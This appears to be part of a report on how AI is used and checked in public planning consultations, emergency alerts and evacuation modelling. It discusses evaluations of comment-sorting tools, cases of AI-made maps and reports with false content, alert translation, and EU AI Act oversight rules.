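An easy first check is to change details that should not matter. Ye and colleagues did this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. They gave each model the same persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The format alone changed one model's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, but changed another's by only one point.

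Results from an evacuation model might be much steadier than results from a game. The only way to find out is to run the simulation many times with different wordings and different language models. If the northwest exit cut evacuation time by 20% to 25% in every version, planners could be fairly sure that the result did not depend on a quirk of the prompt. If the saving ranged from 2% to 40%, they should not put 23.0% in a plan. Even a steady result could be wrong, because all the models might misrepresent how people behave in the same way.

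Few researchers seem to have done this thoroughly. An earlier version of the review by Larooij and Törnberg, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), reports that most of the 35 studies relied on a single run and that none did the sensitivity analysis needed to judge reliability.

Cost is one reason. In an example from Larooij and Törnberg, simulating 100 people takes 100,000 short requests to a model, which would cost about $5 per run at the June 2025 prices they quote for a very cheap model. With the same number of requests per person, a crowd of 13,000 would cost $650 per run, and testing ten wordings with 30 runs each would cost $195,000. A team could test the wordings on a small crowd first and use the full crowd only for the final comparison.

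The more important check is against real events that the model was not trained on. Chen and colleagues kept the Kincade Fire out of the examples their system learned from, which is good practice. But researchers had published studies of that evacuation by 2022, so the underlying language model may already have been trained on accounts of it. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage. An event that happened after the model's training ended is a safer test, as is one with unpublished records, such as a university's own exit counts.

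The test should measure the quantity that the plan will use, such as the number of cars leaving each hour for a road, or the number of people at each exit for a stadium. Planners should also compare the AI simulation with a conventional one, and with a simple guess, such as assuming that the same share of residents will leave as last time. If the AI simulation is no closer than these to what happened, planners have little reason to base a plan on its numbers.

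Many towns will have no suitable event to test against, but they can still make their plans less dependent on the forecast. The town with 10,000 cars could order people out six hours before the fire is due to cut the road, which would leave enough time whether 60% or 90% left at once. It would also need enough firefighters to check on the residents who might stay, as many as 4,000 carloads.

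## Planning consultations: simulated residents and AI summaries of public comments

Councils consult residents partly because residents know things that officials don't, such as which alley floods first or where children cross the road. Researchers have used language models to simulate residents' opinions, much as others have simulated evacuees, and governments use the models to sort and summarise comments from real people. In both cases, officials may believe they have heard from the public when they have only read a model's output.

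### Predicting survey answers after a hurricane

After Hurricane Milton hit Florida in 2024, researchers surveyed 946 residents online about their daily routines and how they had prepared for the storm. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) used the results in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* to test whether a language model could predict people's answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a resident's background, including age, income, housing and past experience of hurricanes, and had it predict 16 answers, half about everyday use of time and half about the hurricane. They then compared its predictions with the real answers of 189 residents.

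The researchers tested seven methods of predicting residents' answers with a model. Given only a resident's background, the model was wrong by an average of 1.06 levels on a five-point scale. The best method also gave it statistics on how the other 757 residents had answered, which reduced the error to 0.99. Showing it the most similar residents, the usual form of retrieval, raised the error slightly to 1.10. Every method did worse on the hurricane questions than on the routine ones. A person's age and job reveal much more about their daily routine than about how frightened they were or whether they could afford shutters.

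An error of one level is large on a five-point scale, which leaves little room for a larger one. If equal numbers of people had chosen each level, somebody who guessed "3" every time would be wrong by an average of 1.2 levels. If 40% of people had answered 3, 20% each 2 and 4, and 10% each 1 and 5, the same guess would be wrong by an average of only 0.8, a smaller error than that of any of the seven methods. Wang and colleagues compared the seven only with one another in this test, so it is unclear how much the model added. They recommend using simulated answers to design a survey, for example to spot a question that everyone would answer the same way, but not to estimate what a population thinks.

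In a second test, the researchers hid some of the real answers and had the model fill them in. In one version, they hid more answers from people with low incomes and people from ethnic minorities. One method's errors on the hurricane questions averaged zero overall, but its answers were 0.41 levels too low for vulnerable residents and 0.34 too high for everyone else. Residents counted as vulnerable if at least two of four things applied: a low income, a minority background, a rented flat or mobile home, or a health difficulty. If a higher score meant more disruption, a county using these answers could send too little help to the people who needed it most, and the overall average would not show the problem.

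The model did better in the hardest version, in which the researchers withheld all the answers vulnerable residents had given about the hurricane, as if the storm had displaced them. With the best AI method, its typical error was slightly smaller than the best conventional method's (1.44 against 1.50). The comparison involved only 72 vulnerable people, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. They also give two figures for the model's average bias in what appears to be the same test. In one, its predictions were slightly too low (−0.12), and in the other they were too high (+0.30).

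This method relied partly on giving the model information about how vulnerable people in the rest of the survey had answered. A county that had surveyed nobody would not have this information. The model also could not reliably predict which groups a survey would under-represent. Wang and colleagues had the model rank groups by how under-represented they would be, and the correlation with the real ranking was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match.

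### Simulated residents in land-use planning

Zhou (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, used a language model to simulate a whole consultation. The model played a planner, who drew up a land-use plan for an urban area, and thousands of residents with different backgrounds, who discussed the plan in their communities and asked for the facilities they needed. To keep the discussion efficient, only some residents spoke in each round while the others listened. The simulated planner then revised the plan in response.

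A language model played all the residents who judged the draft. Zhou scored the finished plans with calculated measures, including residents' satisfaction and access to services. The satisfaction score shows how well a plan suits the simulated residents, but real residents may want something else. Simulated evacuations have the same validation problem, although researchers can compare them with the time a real crowd takes to leave a stadium.

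A companion study, *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (Zhou, Lin and Li, 2024), used the same approach to plan for 1,000 distinct interests. It presents simulated residents as a way to enhance participation, since they take less time and staff than real consultations. They could do so if planners use them before consulting real residents. For example, a simulated wheelchair user might complain that a draft has no step-free route to the clinic. The planner could fix this and then ask real wheelchair users what else is wrong.

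Simulated residents are a poor substitute for consulting real ones. A simulation of a parent may well produce a request for a nursery, because parents often ask for one, but it cannot reveal that the proposed site flooded last February. Real residents can also reject a plan outright, complain about how the council treated them and vote the councillors out.

### How Consult sorts real comments

Unlike simulated residents, AI summaries of public comments start from something that people wrote. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hoped to save officials 75,000 days of manual work a year (*Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, 2025).

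Consult first proposes a list of themes, such as "cost" or "safety", based on all the answers to a question. Officials who know the subject then merge, rename, add or remove themes. A language model assigns each answer one or more themes from the approved list. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials read the original answers.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided the answers between them, reviewed the themes Consult had assigned and corrected any they disagreed with. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of the answers.

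The evaluation also used an F1 score, which gives partial credit. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, and the official thinks it should have A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes are right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three correct themes, so its recall is 2/3. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

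Consult's average score was 0.76. People also disagree about themes, and in an earlier evaluation two human reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other. Consult's score therefore does not mean that 24% of its work was wrong.

A much larger test followed on a consultation about disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was more similar to the reviewers than they were to one another, since it scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

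This is less impressive than it sounds because the reviewers all started from Consult's answer. Single reviewers left that answer unchanged 73% of the time. If two reviewers did so independently, both would leave it unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and they would agree on the other answers only if they made identical changes. Each reviewer would therefore tend to be closer to Consult than to a colleague, even if Consult were no better than either of them. The two reviewers actually agreed exactly on 65% of answers. Officials also gave more feedback on the themes between the two comparisons, which may have raised Consult's score.

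The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tool and includes a blind test, in which people assigned themes without seeing the AI's answers. These two evaluations of Consult lack such a test.

| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's answer first? | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
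| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| CAT, blind test | No | 0.75 |

The CAT's two tests used different comments, so the gap between their scores may not be entirely due to reviewers seeing the tool's answers. But the Department for Transport itself warns that people may anchor on the AI's suggestions, so an office comparing products should ask for the score from reviewers who hadn't seen the AI's answers.

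### What happens to rare objections

Both evaluations of Consult checked whether it ranked the most common themes correctly, and it nearly did. Makinson and colleagues argue that this order usually matters more to policymakers than exact counts. That is reasonable for a national policy on cosmetic procedures, but planning applications are different. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, an article on English planning, points out that officers must consider an issue on its merits whether one person raises it or fifty do.

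Consult had trouble with points that no theme covered. In the Scottish test, it labelled such answers "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used that label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", which it had applied to people who had given a reason.

The reviewers also made mistakes. They sometimes chose "Other" because they had overlooked an existing theme. Afterwards, they felt that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing points before they changed it, so officials can also lose objections when they shorten a list of themes.

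In the disability test, reviewers found that 4.5% of answers made a substantive point that no theme covered. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but 4.5% of the 70,738 answers in that phase is about 3,200. The check on the order of themes also excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, because small changes in a low count can move a theme several places. Reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so Consult left out a correct theme more often than it assigned a wrong one.

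The CAT looks separately for rare themes that may matter to policy, which the Department for Transport calls "golden insights". This is a good idea, but its success is hard to measure. In live use, the CAT found 90% of the rare themes on the officials' final lists. However, the officials drew up those lists after seeing the CAT's suggestions, and for large consultations they read only a random sample of the comments. The 90% figure therefore leaves out any rare theme that both the CAT and the officials missed.

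The Department for Transport suggests, for example, reading a sample of 120 responses when there are 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each in at least 5% of responses. Any one of those themes would have at least a 99.8% chance of appearing in the sample, but a point made by only one person would have a 2.4% chance.

### One comment in 200

Suppose a town proposes 80 homes beside a brook, with an emergency exit along Mill Lane, and receives 200 comments. One resident writes that when the brook rises, the water runs down Mill Lane before it reaches any houses. Nobody else mentions this, and it is not on the flood map. The AI tool that sorts the comments by theme has no theme for flooding, so it files this one under traffic.

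| Main point of the comment | Comments | Sorted correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 90 | 86 | 96% |
| School places | 55 | 52 | 95% |
| Design | 34 | 33 | 97% |
| Support for the homes | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Flood route | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All comments | 200 | 190 | 95% |

The tool is 95% accurate, and its ten mistakes are too few to change the order of the four main themes. The officer tells the committee that residents worry most about traffic. The committee then makes an omission error by approving an emergency exit that will be under water when people need it.

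A random spot check would probably miss the comment about the flood. A more accurate tool might not help either, because it could sort 199 of the 200 comments correctly and still get the flood comment wrong.

It would help more to search for comments that report a specific place, danger or legal problem, however few there are. A language model is well suited to this search, and false alarms take little time to check. If it flagged 30 comments, an officer could read them in half an hour, at a minute each, and ask an engineer to look at the lane. With only 200 comments, though, the officer could read them all in under four hours.

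### False neighbours and borrowed objections

Some of the comments councils receive are themselves AI output. In April 2026, a businessman pleaded guilty to making false statements after sending Westminster City Council objections to the reopening of the nightclub Heaven. Lepone (2026), in *Court case finds resident guilty of sending AI-generated complaint emails*, reports that he sent them in his neighbours' names and that police thought AI had probably produced them. He received a 12-month conditional discharge, according to The Developer's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*.

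A planning lawyer had become suspicious and ran the letters through an AI detector, and police then traced them through IP addresses. The tracing is better evidence because detectors make mistakes and many honest people write with AI. The offence was using false identities, and it would have been the same if he had written every word himself. But AI makes it easy to write several letters that sound like different people, and a tool that sorts comments by theme would count each letter as coming from a different resident.

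*How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes an objector to 160 new homes who accidentally sent the council their entire conversation with ChatGPT. The resident had asked for a letter about some concerns, then asked if there was anything to add. ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative effect of development, none of which the resident had apparently mentioned. These objections may be valid, and the site may well flood. But an officer who read only the final letter would think the resident had noticed a flood risk, when ChatGPT had only listed it as a possible objection.

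The same article quotes a planning inspector's decision on the costs of an appeal in Wiltshire. The inspector suspected that an objector had used AI for a long document full of appeal decisions and case law, "something which undeclared, would in my view amount to unreasonable behaviour". In the quoted passages, the inspector bases this suspicion on the document's scope, layout and phrasing, and does not identify a false citation.

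There is less evidence of invented law in planning disputes than the warnings suggest. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, cites two court cases involving fabricated legal authorities but notes that neither concerned planning. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* forbids such platforms to invent case law or local plan policies, which shows concern about the problem but not how often it happens. An invented policy would be more dangerous in an officer's report than in an objection, because councillors expect officers to have checked the rules.

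AI-written comments also make the tests of summaries harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite research in which over a third of respondents on Prolific, a site that recruits people for surveys, admitted using language models to write open-ended answers. The Department for Transport used answers from people recruited through Prolific for eight of the 11 questions in its blind test. If AI wrote some of those answers, they may have been easier to sort than the comments residents normally send.

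### Speed, reach and being heard

The Department for Transport estimates that the CAT, which has already analysed 200,000 responses, cuts the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50% to 70%. In *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes*, Carey reports enthusiasm at a shared planning service that used AI on comments about its local plan. A council could spend the time it saves on meeting residents who never fill in consultation forms.

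AI can also process comments that officials would not read. In very large consultations, officials sometimes analyse only a sample, which can easily miss a warning from a single resident. A tool that processes every comment could be much better at catching such warnings, if it is designed to flag unusual comments as well as common ones.

Consult also seemed to do no worse on disabled people's comments than on others'. Reviewers changed its themes for 27.0% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of answers from those who did not. This is more encouraging than the hurricane experiment, in which the model's guesses were worst for vulnerable residents.

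The danger is that officials read only the summary. DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official transparency record, describes how analysts could use the tool's counts to start drafting a consultation report sooner. An official who drafts from a chart and then looks for quotations to illustrate it, much as Tromsø's officials looked for sources, may never read the comments that don't fit the chart.

AI summaries are much safer when the original comments are kept, because anyone who doubts a summary can check it against what people wrote. Simulated responses can't be checked this way because there are no original comments behind them. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, requires councils that summarise documents with AI to send the originals too. In its guidance, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, the Inspectorate warns that a summary could leave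 out something the inspector needs to consider.

Councils could also let residents do some of the checking. An automatic email could tell each person how the council had classified their comment and ask whether it had missed anything. The resident who wrote about the brook would see that their comment had been classified as "traffic" and could write back.

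## Weather maps, emergency alerts and reports used under time pressure

An official issuing a flood warning may have only minutes to check it, whereas a council can spend a week asking residents whether it has misread their comments. Any mistake in the warning reaches the public almost as soon as the official approves it. Some weather and emergency offices have already published AI-made graphics with errors, although the best-known example was published on a day of fairly mild wind.

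### A wind forecast for towns that do not exist

On Saturday 3 January 2026, the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie in Idaho on social media. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the area of larger gusts. Neither place exists, and several other names on the map were wrong. The agency confirmed that the errors were linked to generative AI, Mellen (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *‘Whata Bod’*.

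The office had used AI to make the base map, the background of places on which forecasters display their figures. Nothing in the agency's account suggests that AI produced the wind forecast or that the forecast was wrong. But a forecast is useful only if people can tell where it applies, and the map showed a place called Whata Bod, which does not exist. The agency's spokeswoman called the names "illegible", which understates the problem, because a reader from outside the area could read them easily and believe them.

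The map stayed up for about two days. The office deleted it on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it, and posted a corrected version. Mellen does not say who first spotted the invented towns, but the office seems not to have acted until a reporter called. Anyone could have found the errors in a minute by comparing the map with an ordinary road map.

The agency told Mellen that AI is not commonly used for public-facing content but is not prohibited. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, said that the agency's policy is to label experimental products and that the missing label was probably "just an oversight". A label might have made readers more careful, but the towns would still have been wrong. The agency may have had an earlier warning on 25 November, when its office in Rapid City, South Dakota, posted a forecast with misspelt place names and the logo of Google's Gemini.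 The agency did not confirm that AI had made that forecast.

There is no evidence that the Idaho map misled anyone about the wind. The experts Mellen interviewed worried more about trust, including trust in the AI models that now help predict the weather, which are quite different from map-drawing tools. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021) cites research suggesting that repeated false alarms or false information can lead people to ignore later alerts, and notes that owners of newer phones can switch some alerts off. One flawed map is unlikely to make people ignore alerts, but a series of them might.

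An AI graphic published in October 2026 got the hazard itself wrong. Hurricane Isaias had hit the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, and a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's picture of where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. The story comes from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and heard it from a meteorologist. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," Myers told Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*

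The manager was trying to get people to focus on the risk to the county, and someone with that aim has little reason to question a picture that makes the danger vivid. The error was also harder to catch than the one in Idaho, because any resident can look up a town but few can tell whether a band of wind is in the right place.

### Whether AI can write a better alert

Many emergency managers write poor alerts, which is the best argument for letting AI help. Bittle reports that they tend to use jargon and leave things out. In *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, written testimony from December 2025, Sutton lists five things that an alert must contain: who is sending it, what the hazard is, where it is, when it will happen and what people should do. Fewer than 8.5% of the Wireless Emergency Alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022 contained all five.

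Even a fairly complete alert can be useless if nobody understands it. Snair, Miller and Erwin give an example in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, set in an imaginary county where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. The alert orders everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately". SIP stands for "shelter in place", which means going indoors and staying there. Snair and colleagues promote using AI to draft alerts, and a language model could certainly rewrite this one in plain English within the 90 or 360 characters that a phone alert allows.

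The model could change the instruction while improving the prose. If it changed "shelter in place" to "leave the area", the alert would still read well, but it would send people out into the gas. A model asked for a complete message may also fill in details the officer left out. If nobody gave it the shelter's address, it could invent one, much as models invent references when required to provide them.

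There is stronger evidence for *The Warning Lexicon*, a tool that involves no AI. It is a set of prepared statements about what each hazard can do and how people should protect themselves, which officials can quickly assemble into an alert. In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) compared alerts built this way with those officials normally send. The 973 participants all came from New York City, according to a presentation by Sutton (2025). People who saw the standardised alert understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act on it. It outperformed even complete ordinary alerts, so wording and order seem to matter as well as contents.

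This experiment did not test AI drafts, but its results suggest comparing them with alerts written from a prepared template. More than nine in ten official alerts were incomplete, so a model could easily improve on the average one. Improving on a template would be much harder, and a template can't make up a shelter that doesn't exist. A fair test would give officials the same facts and the same few minutes, with some using a template and others a language model. Residents who did not know how each alert was written would then say what they had understood, and someone else would separately count the false statements.

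Researchers have begun to build datasets for such tests. *CrisiText* (Gonella, 2025) describes a dataset of warnings that follow experts' written guidelines, each paired with three weaker versions, and uses it to compare ways of getting language models to write warnings. This can measure how closely a model follows the guidelines, but not whether people would evacuate after reading its warnings.

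Recipients may also react to AI's involvement itself. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested this with 1,500 people and AI-written public health messages. When a message was well written and unlabelled, people did not suspect AI. Those who were told at the start found the message less credible and retained 17% less information. But when people learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially.

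The result may not carry over to evacuation orders, which are more urgent than public health advice, and someone who can see smoke may not care who wrote the alert. If it does, the Idaho and Alabama cases followed the more damaging course, because the public learned about the AI after the mistake. An agency could explain before an emergency how it uses AI and who approves each message, instead of putting a label in a 90-character alert. Whether this would preserve trust is untested.

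Reactions may also vary between communities. Researchers in Austin, Texas, surveyed residents who speak Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about AI-generated emergency messages. One researcher told Texas Connect, a University of Texas publication, that trust in AI "is not uniform across populations". The team struggled to recruit participants, partly because some communities trust institutions less, so the survey may have missed the most distrustful people.

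### When a translation changes the urgency

Those residents may depend on a translated alert that an English-speaking duty officer cannot check. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested how well four freely available models translated about 2,000 sentences on Covid-19 between English and each of 30 languages. They scored the results out of 100 by how closely the wording matched human translations, and considered scores above 50 suitable for communicating broadly with the public.

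When translating from English, even the best model for each language passed that mark in only four of the 30 languages: Kinyarwanda, Burmese, Kurmanji Kurdish and Western Persian. Three of the four models translated worse on average from English than into it. Any of these three would therefore translate residents' messages to an American control room better than the control room's replies.

Some of the scores look wrong, however. NLLB-200, which Meta built specifically for translation, scored 45 for Nigerian Fulfulde but less than 6 for Latin American Spanish. For four other languages, the published results give identical figures for two different measures. An emergency office should test translation in the languages it uses rather than rely on these scores.

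Ticona and Anastasopoulos then studied urgency ratings. They had ChatGPT-4o-mini write short disaster scenarios, selected 100 and used a small version of NLLB-200 to translate them into 29 languages. Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model from Meta, rated each version on a six-step scale from "not urgent" to "critical". The table shows its ratings for the four scenarios where they varied most across six languages.

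| Language | Major gas leak | Rivers rising rapidly | Wind, minor damage possible | Tornado in city centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Critical | Medium | High | Critical |
| Spanish | High | High | Critical | Low |
| Indonesian | Critical | Low | Low | Medium |
| Marathi | Low | Critical | Medium | Critical |
| Chinese | Medium | High | Not urgent | Medium |
| Amharic | Not urgent | Not urgent | No valid rating | Not urgent |

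A control room that used this model to sort incoming messages could leave an Amharic speaker's report of a gas leak at the bottom of the list. The translations may not be the main cause of such errors. Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, including just two of the six in the table, and the version tested was very small. It was unreliable even in English, where it rated wind that might cause minor damage as more urgent than rapidly rising rivers. Larger current models would probably do much better.

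The study is also weak evidence about how people perceive a translated warning. Eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, rated half of the scenarios in English and half in their own language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that people judged urgency consistently across languages. But nobody rated the same scenario in both languages, so differences between people could hide or mimic differences between languages. The conclusion also fits poorly with the published breakdowns of how ratings changed, one for people and one for the model. In both, no scenario rated critical in English kept that rating in translation.

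One English scenario includes the instruction to "open community shelters" as the rivers rise. The Spanish translation uses "abriendo" ("opening"), so the instruction reads like a description of something already happening. Staff could assume that a colleague was opening the shelters. In the Chinese translation of the gas leak scenario, the word for the gas most naturally means "atmosphere". A native speaker would notice either error immediately, but the officer sending the message might not.

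Better training could reduce such errors. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026) describes a way of adapting models with crisis-related texts to translate messages from Italy's civil protection department into simplified English. Short, simple sentences also make a translation easier for a person to check.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A false AI-assisted report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme apparently came close to causing a military operation. The report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

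CNN relied on four unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check the details. Two said armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the other two said military planes were in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Before the operation began, an analyst at special operations command found that the report was AI-generated. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

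The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that "officials" found the error and that US Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding.

If the account is accurate, the false output changed the military's preparations but not its final action. Someone discovered the error by tracing the claim back to its source. In Birmingham, the police had almost seven weeks to trace the claim about the West Ham match and nobody did, so having more time does not guarantee that anyone will check.

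The military also had time to check. A navy can usually follow a ship for another hour, and it has reason to wait because a boarding is hard to undo. But the water keeps coming while an officer checks a flood warning.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a flash flood is heading for a town, and an AI-drafted alert names an escape route. The route has a 4% chance of going through an underpass that floods early. If it does, 100 people who would otherwise have been safe will drive into the water. For every minute the alert is late, two people fail to get out in time.

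If the officer sends the draft at once, the route puts an average of four people in danger (4% of 100). The officer could spend one minute comparing the route with the road log, which would catch three-quarters of such errors. Checking every statement in the draft would catch them all but take five minutes.

| Check before sending | Delay | Sent into the underpass, on average | Warned too late | Total in danger |
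|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Route only | 1 minute | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Every statement | 5 minutes | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The short check is the best choice here, and the thorough one is worse than not checking at all. In general, a check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × people the error would harm > minutes of delay × people harmed per minute

How much to check depends on the situation. If the flood is due tomorrow, a five-minute delay would do almost no harm, and the officer should check everything. If someone had verified the town's escape routes last month and cut the chance of a bad one to 0.5%, sending the draft at once would endanger 0.5 people on average, and even a one-minute check would do more harm than good. Officials will rarely know these numbers, but they can usually tell whether a few minutes matter and which mistake in the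 draft could kill someone.

An officer can also send what is already certain and check the rest afterwards. For example, "Ashby Fire: flash flood on Oak Creek now. Go uphill. Don't drive through water." has 79 characters and contains all five of Sutton's elements. A second alert could name the route once somebody has confirmed it. *Tale of Seven Alerts* warns that too many messages can make people stop reading them, so this approach works better when there are few alerts.

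It also helps if the officer decides on the hazard, the area and the action before opening the AI draft, because people in a hurry tend to stay with the first answer they see. The officer can then compare the draft with their own decisions in seconds.

An extra approval always takes time, but it catches an error only if the person signing checks the facts.

### What to check before the storm

Much of an alert's wording does not depend on the particular emergency, so an office can check it in advance. According to Hagerty's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork*, a Rolling Stone article on American alerting, the regional alert administrator for a group of 15 cities spent days preparing with local officials before a tropical storm reached Los Angeles in August 2023. They drafted sample alerts that warned of flooding, told people to stay off the roads and explained where to find help, so when the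 rain came they could adapt a message instead of writing a new one.

| Part of the message | Check in advance | Check on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A specialist approves the wording for each hazard | Does this hazard call for leaving or staying indoors? |
| Places and base maps | Staff compare every name with an official list | Is the right area marked? |
| Translations | Native speakers approve each template | Are the places, times and numbers the same in every language? |
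| Escape routes | Engineers rule out roads that flood | Is the road open now? |
| Shelters | Staff confirm addresses and wheelchair access | Is the shelter open, and does it have room? |

Missoula's forecasters could have used the same verified base map every day, because the locations of towns do not change. Translations take more work, but the amount is manageable. A county with 20 templates and eight languages would need 160 short translations, which native speakers could check in about 27 hours at ten minutes each. They should also test each template with real place names and times, because inserting a name can change the surrounding grammar in some languages.

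A mistake in a template recurs in every alert that uses it, so templates deserve a more thorough check than a single message. The office should also test them on residents, who may not know what "shelter in place" means.

Once these parts exist, an officer could describe the emergency and have a language model pick a template and fill in the blanks, while ordinary software rejects any place not on the official list. Somebody would still have to phone the shelter to check that it is open. The model might wrongly pick the evacuation template for the ammonia leak, but an officer can spot one wrong choice among 20 familiar messages more quickly than one wrong phrase in a new paragraph.

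## Who answers for wrong advice: the law and official rules

An official who approves an AI-drafted warning without checking it may later have to answer for it, but the rules differ between countries. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, is unusual in naming automation bias. However, its oversight duties do not cover most everyday drafting of the kind that went wrong in Tromsø and South Africa. Older law on public decisions applies much more widely because it requires an authority to establish its facts properly, whatever tool it uses.

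### Article 14 and the duty to stay aware

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain products, some of the products themselves, and systems intended for purposes listed in Annex III. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the one that uses it, such as a council or a fire service.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Act calls automation bias.

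Making people aware of automation bias is a modest aim, since wrong advice lowered the scores even of the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether a duty to raise awareness is enough. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider that displays a warning on the screen still has no control over a manager who brings a deadline forward.

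When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the Act bars anyone from acting on the match until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require similar verification for other high-risk advice.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Public authorities must also register their use of it. Article 26 does not mention giving overseers time to do the checking, although "support" could reasonably include enough time for this.

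Another duty in the Act covers every organisation that uses AI at work, including a council whose staff use ChatGPT. It originally required them to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this, so that organisations must take measures that "support the development" of literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Tromsø posted a link to its AI policy on its intranet but trained nobody to follow it. A council in an EU country that did the same might now argue that the link counts as such a measure.

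### Which emergency uses are high-risk

Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching emergency services, as well as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure* give examples from draft guidelines.

| Use of AI | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
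| Flagging life-threatening calls for a human call-taker | High-risk |
| Recommending where to send crews during a wildfire | High-risk |
| Ranking places to station firefighters before a likely fire, with a commander confirming | Exempt |
| Transcribing unclear emergency calls | Not covered |
| Forecasting floods or the spread of a wildfire | Not covered |
| Running simulated disasters for training | Not covered |
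| Adjusting traffic lights to traffic | High-risk |
| Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | Not covered |

The exemption for stationing firefighters rests on the idea that the AI only prepares an assessment for human analysts and a commander to evaluate and confirm. This assumes the commander would notice a bad ranking, which automation bias makes doubtful. The exemption is much easier to defend if the commander has a day to consider the ranking than if they must approve it quickly as the wind rises.

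The line between high-risk and excluded tools is also hard to draw for software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid, because the same software could fall on either side. The draft treats such a tool as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutting down part of the grid. It excludes a tool that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, on the grounds that the tool only enriches the operator's decision.

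The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A control room that installs a call-ranking system today and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applies.

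### Three documents under the Act

Suppose a control room in an EU country buys a system that recommends the order in which to respond to emergency calls. This is clearly a high-risk use, even if a person makes the final choice. From December 2027, the provider of a new system would have to design it so that people can oversee it, and the control room would have to keep its logs and appoint competent people to oversee it.

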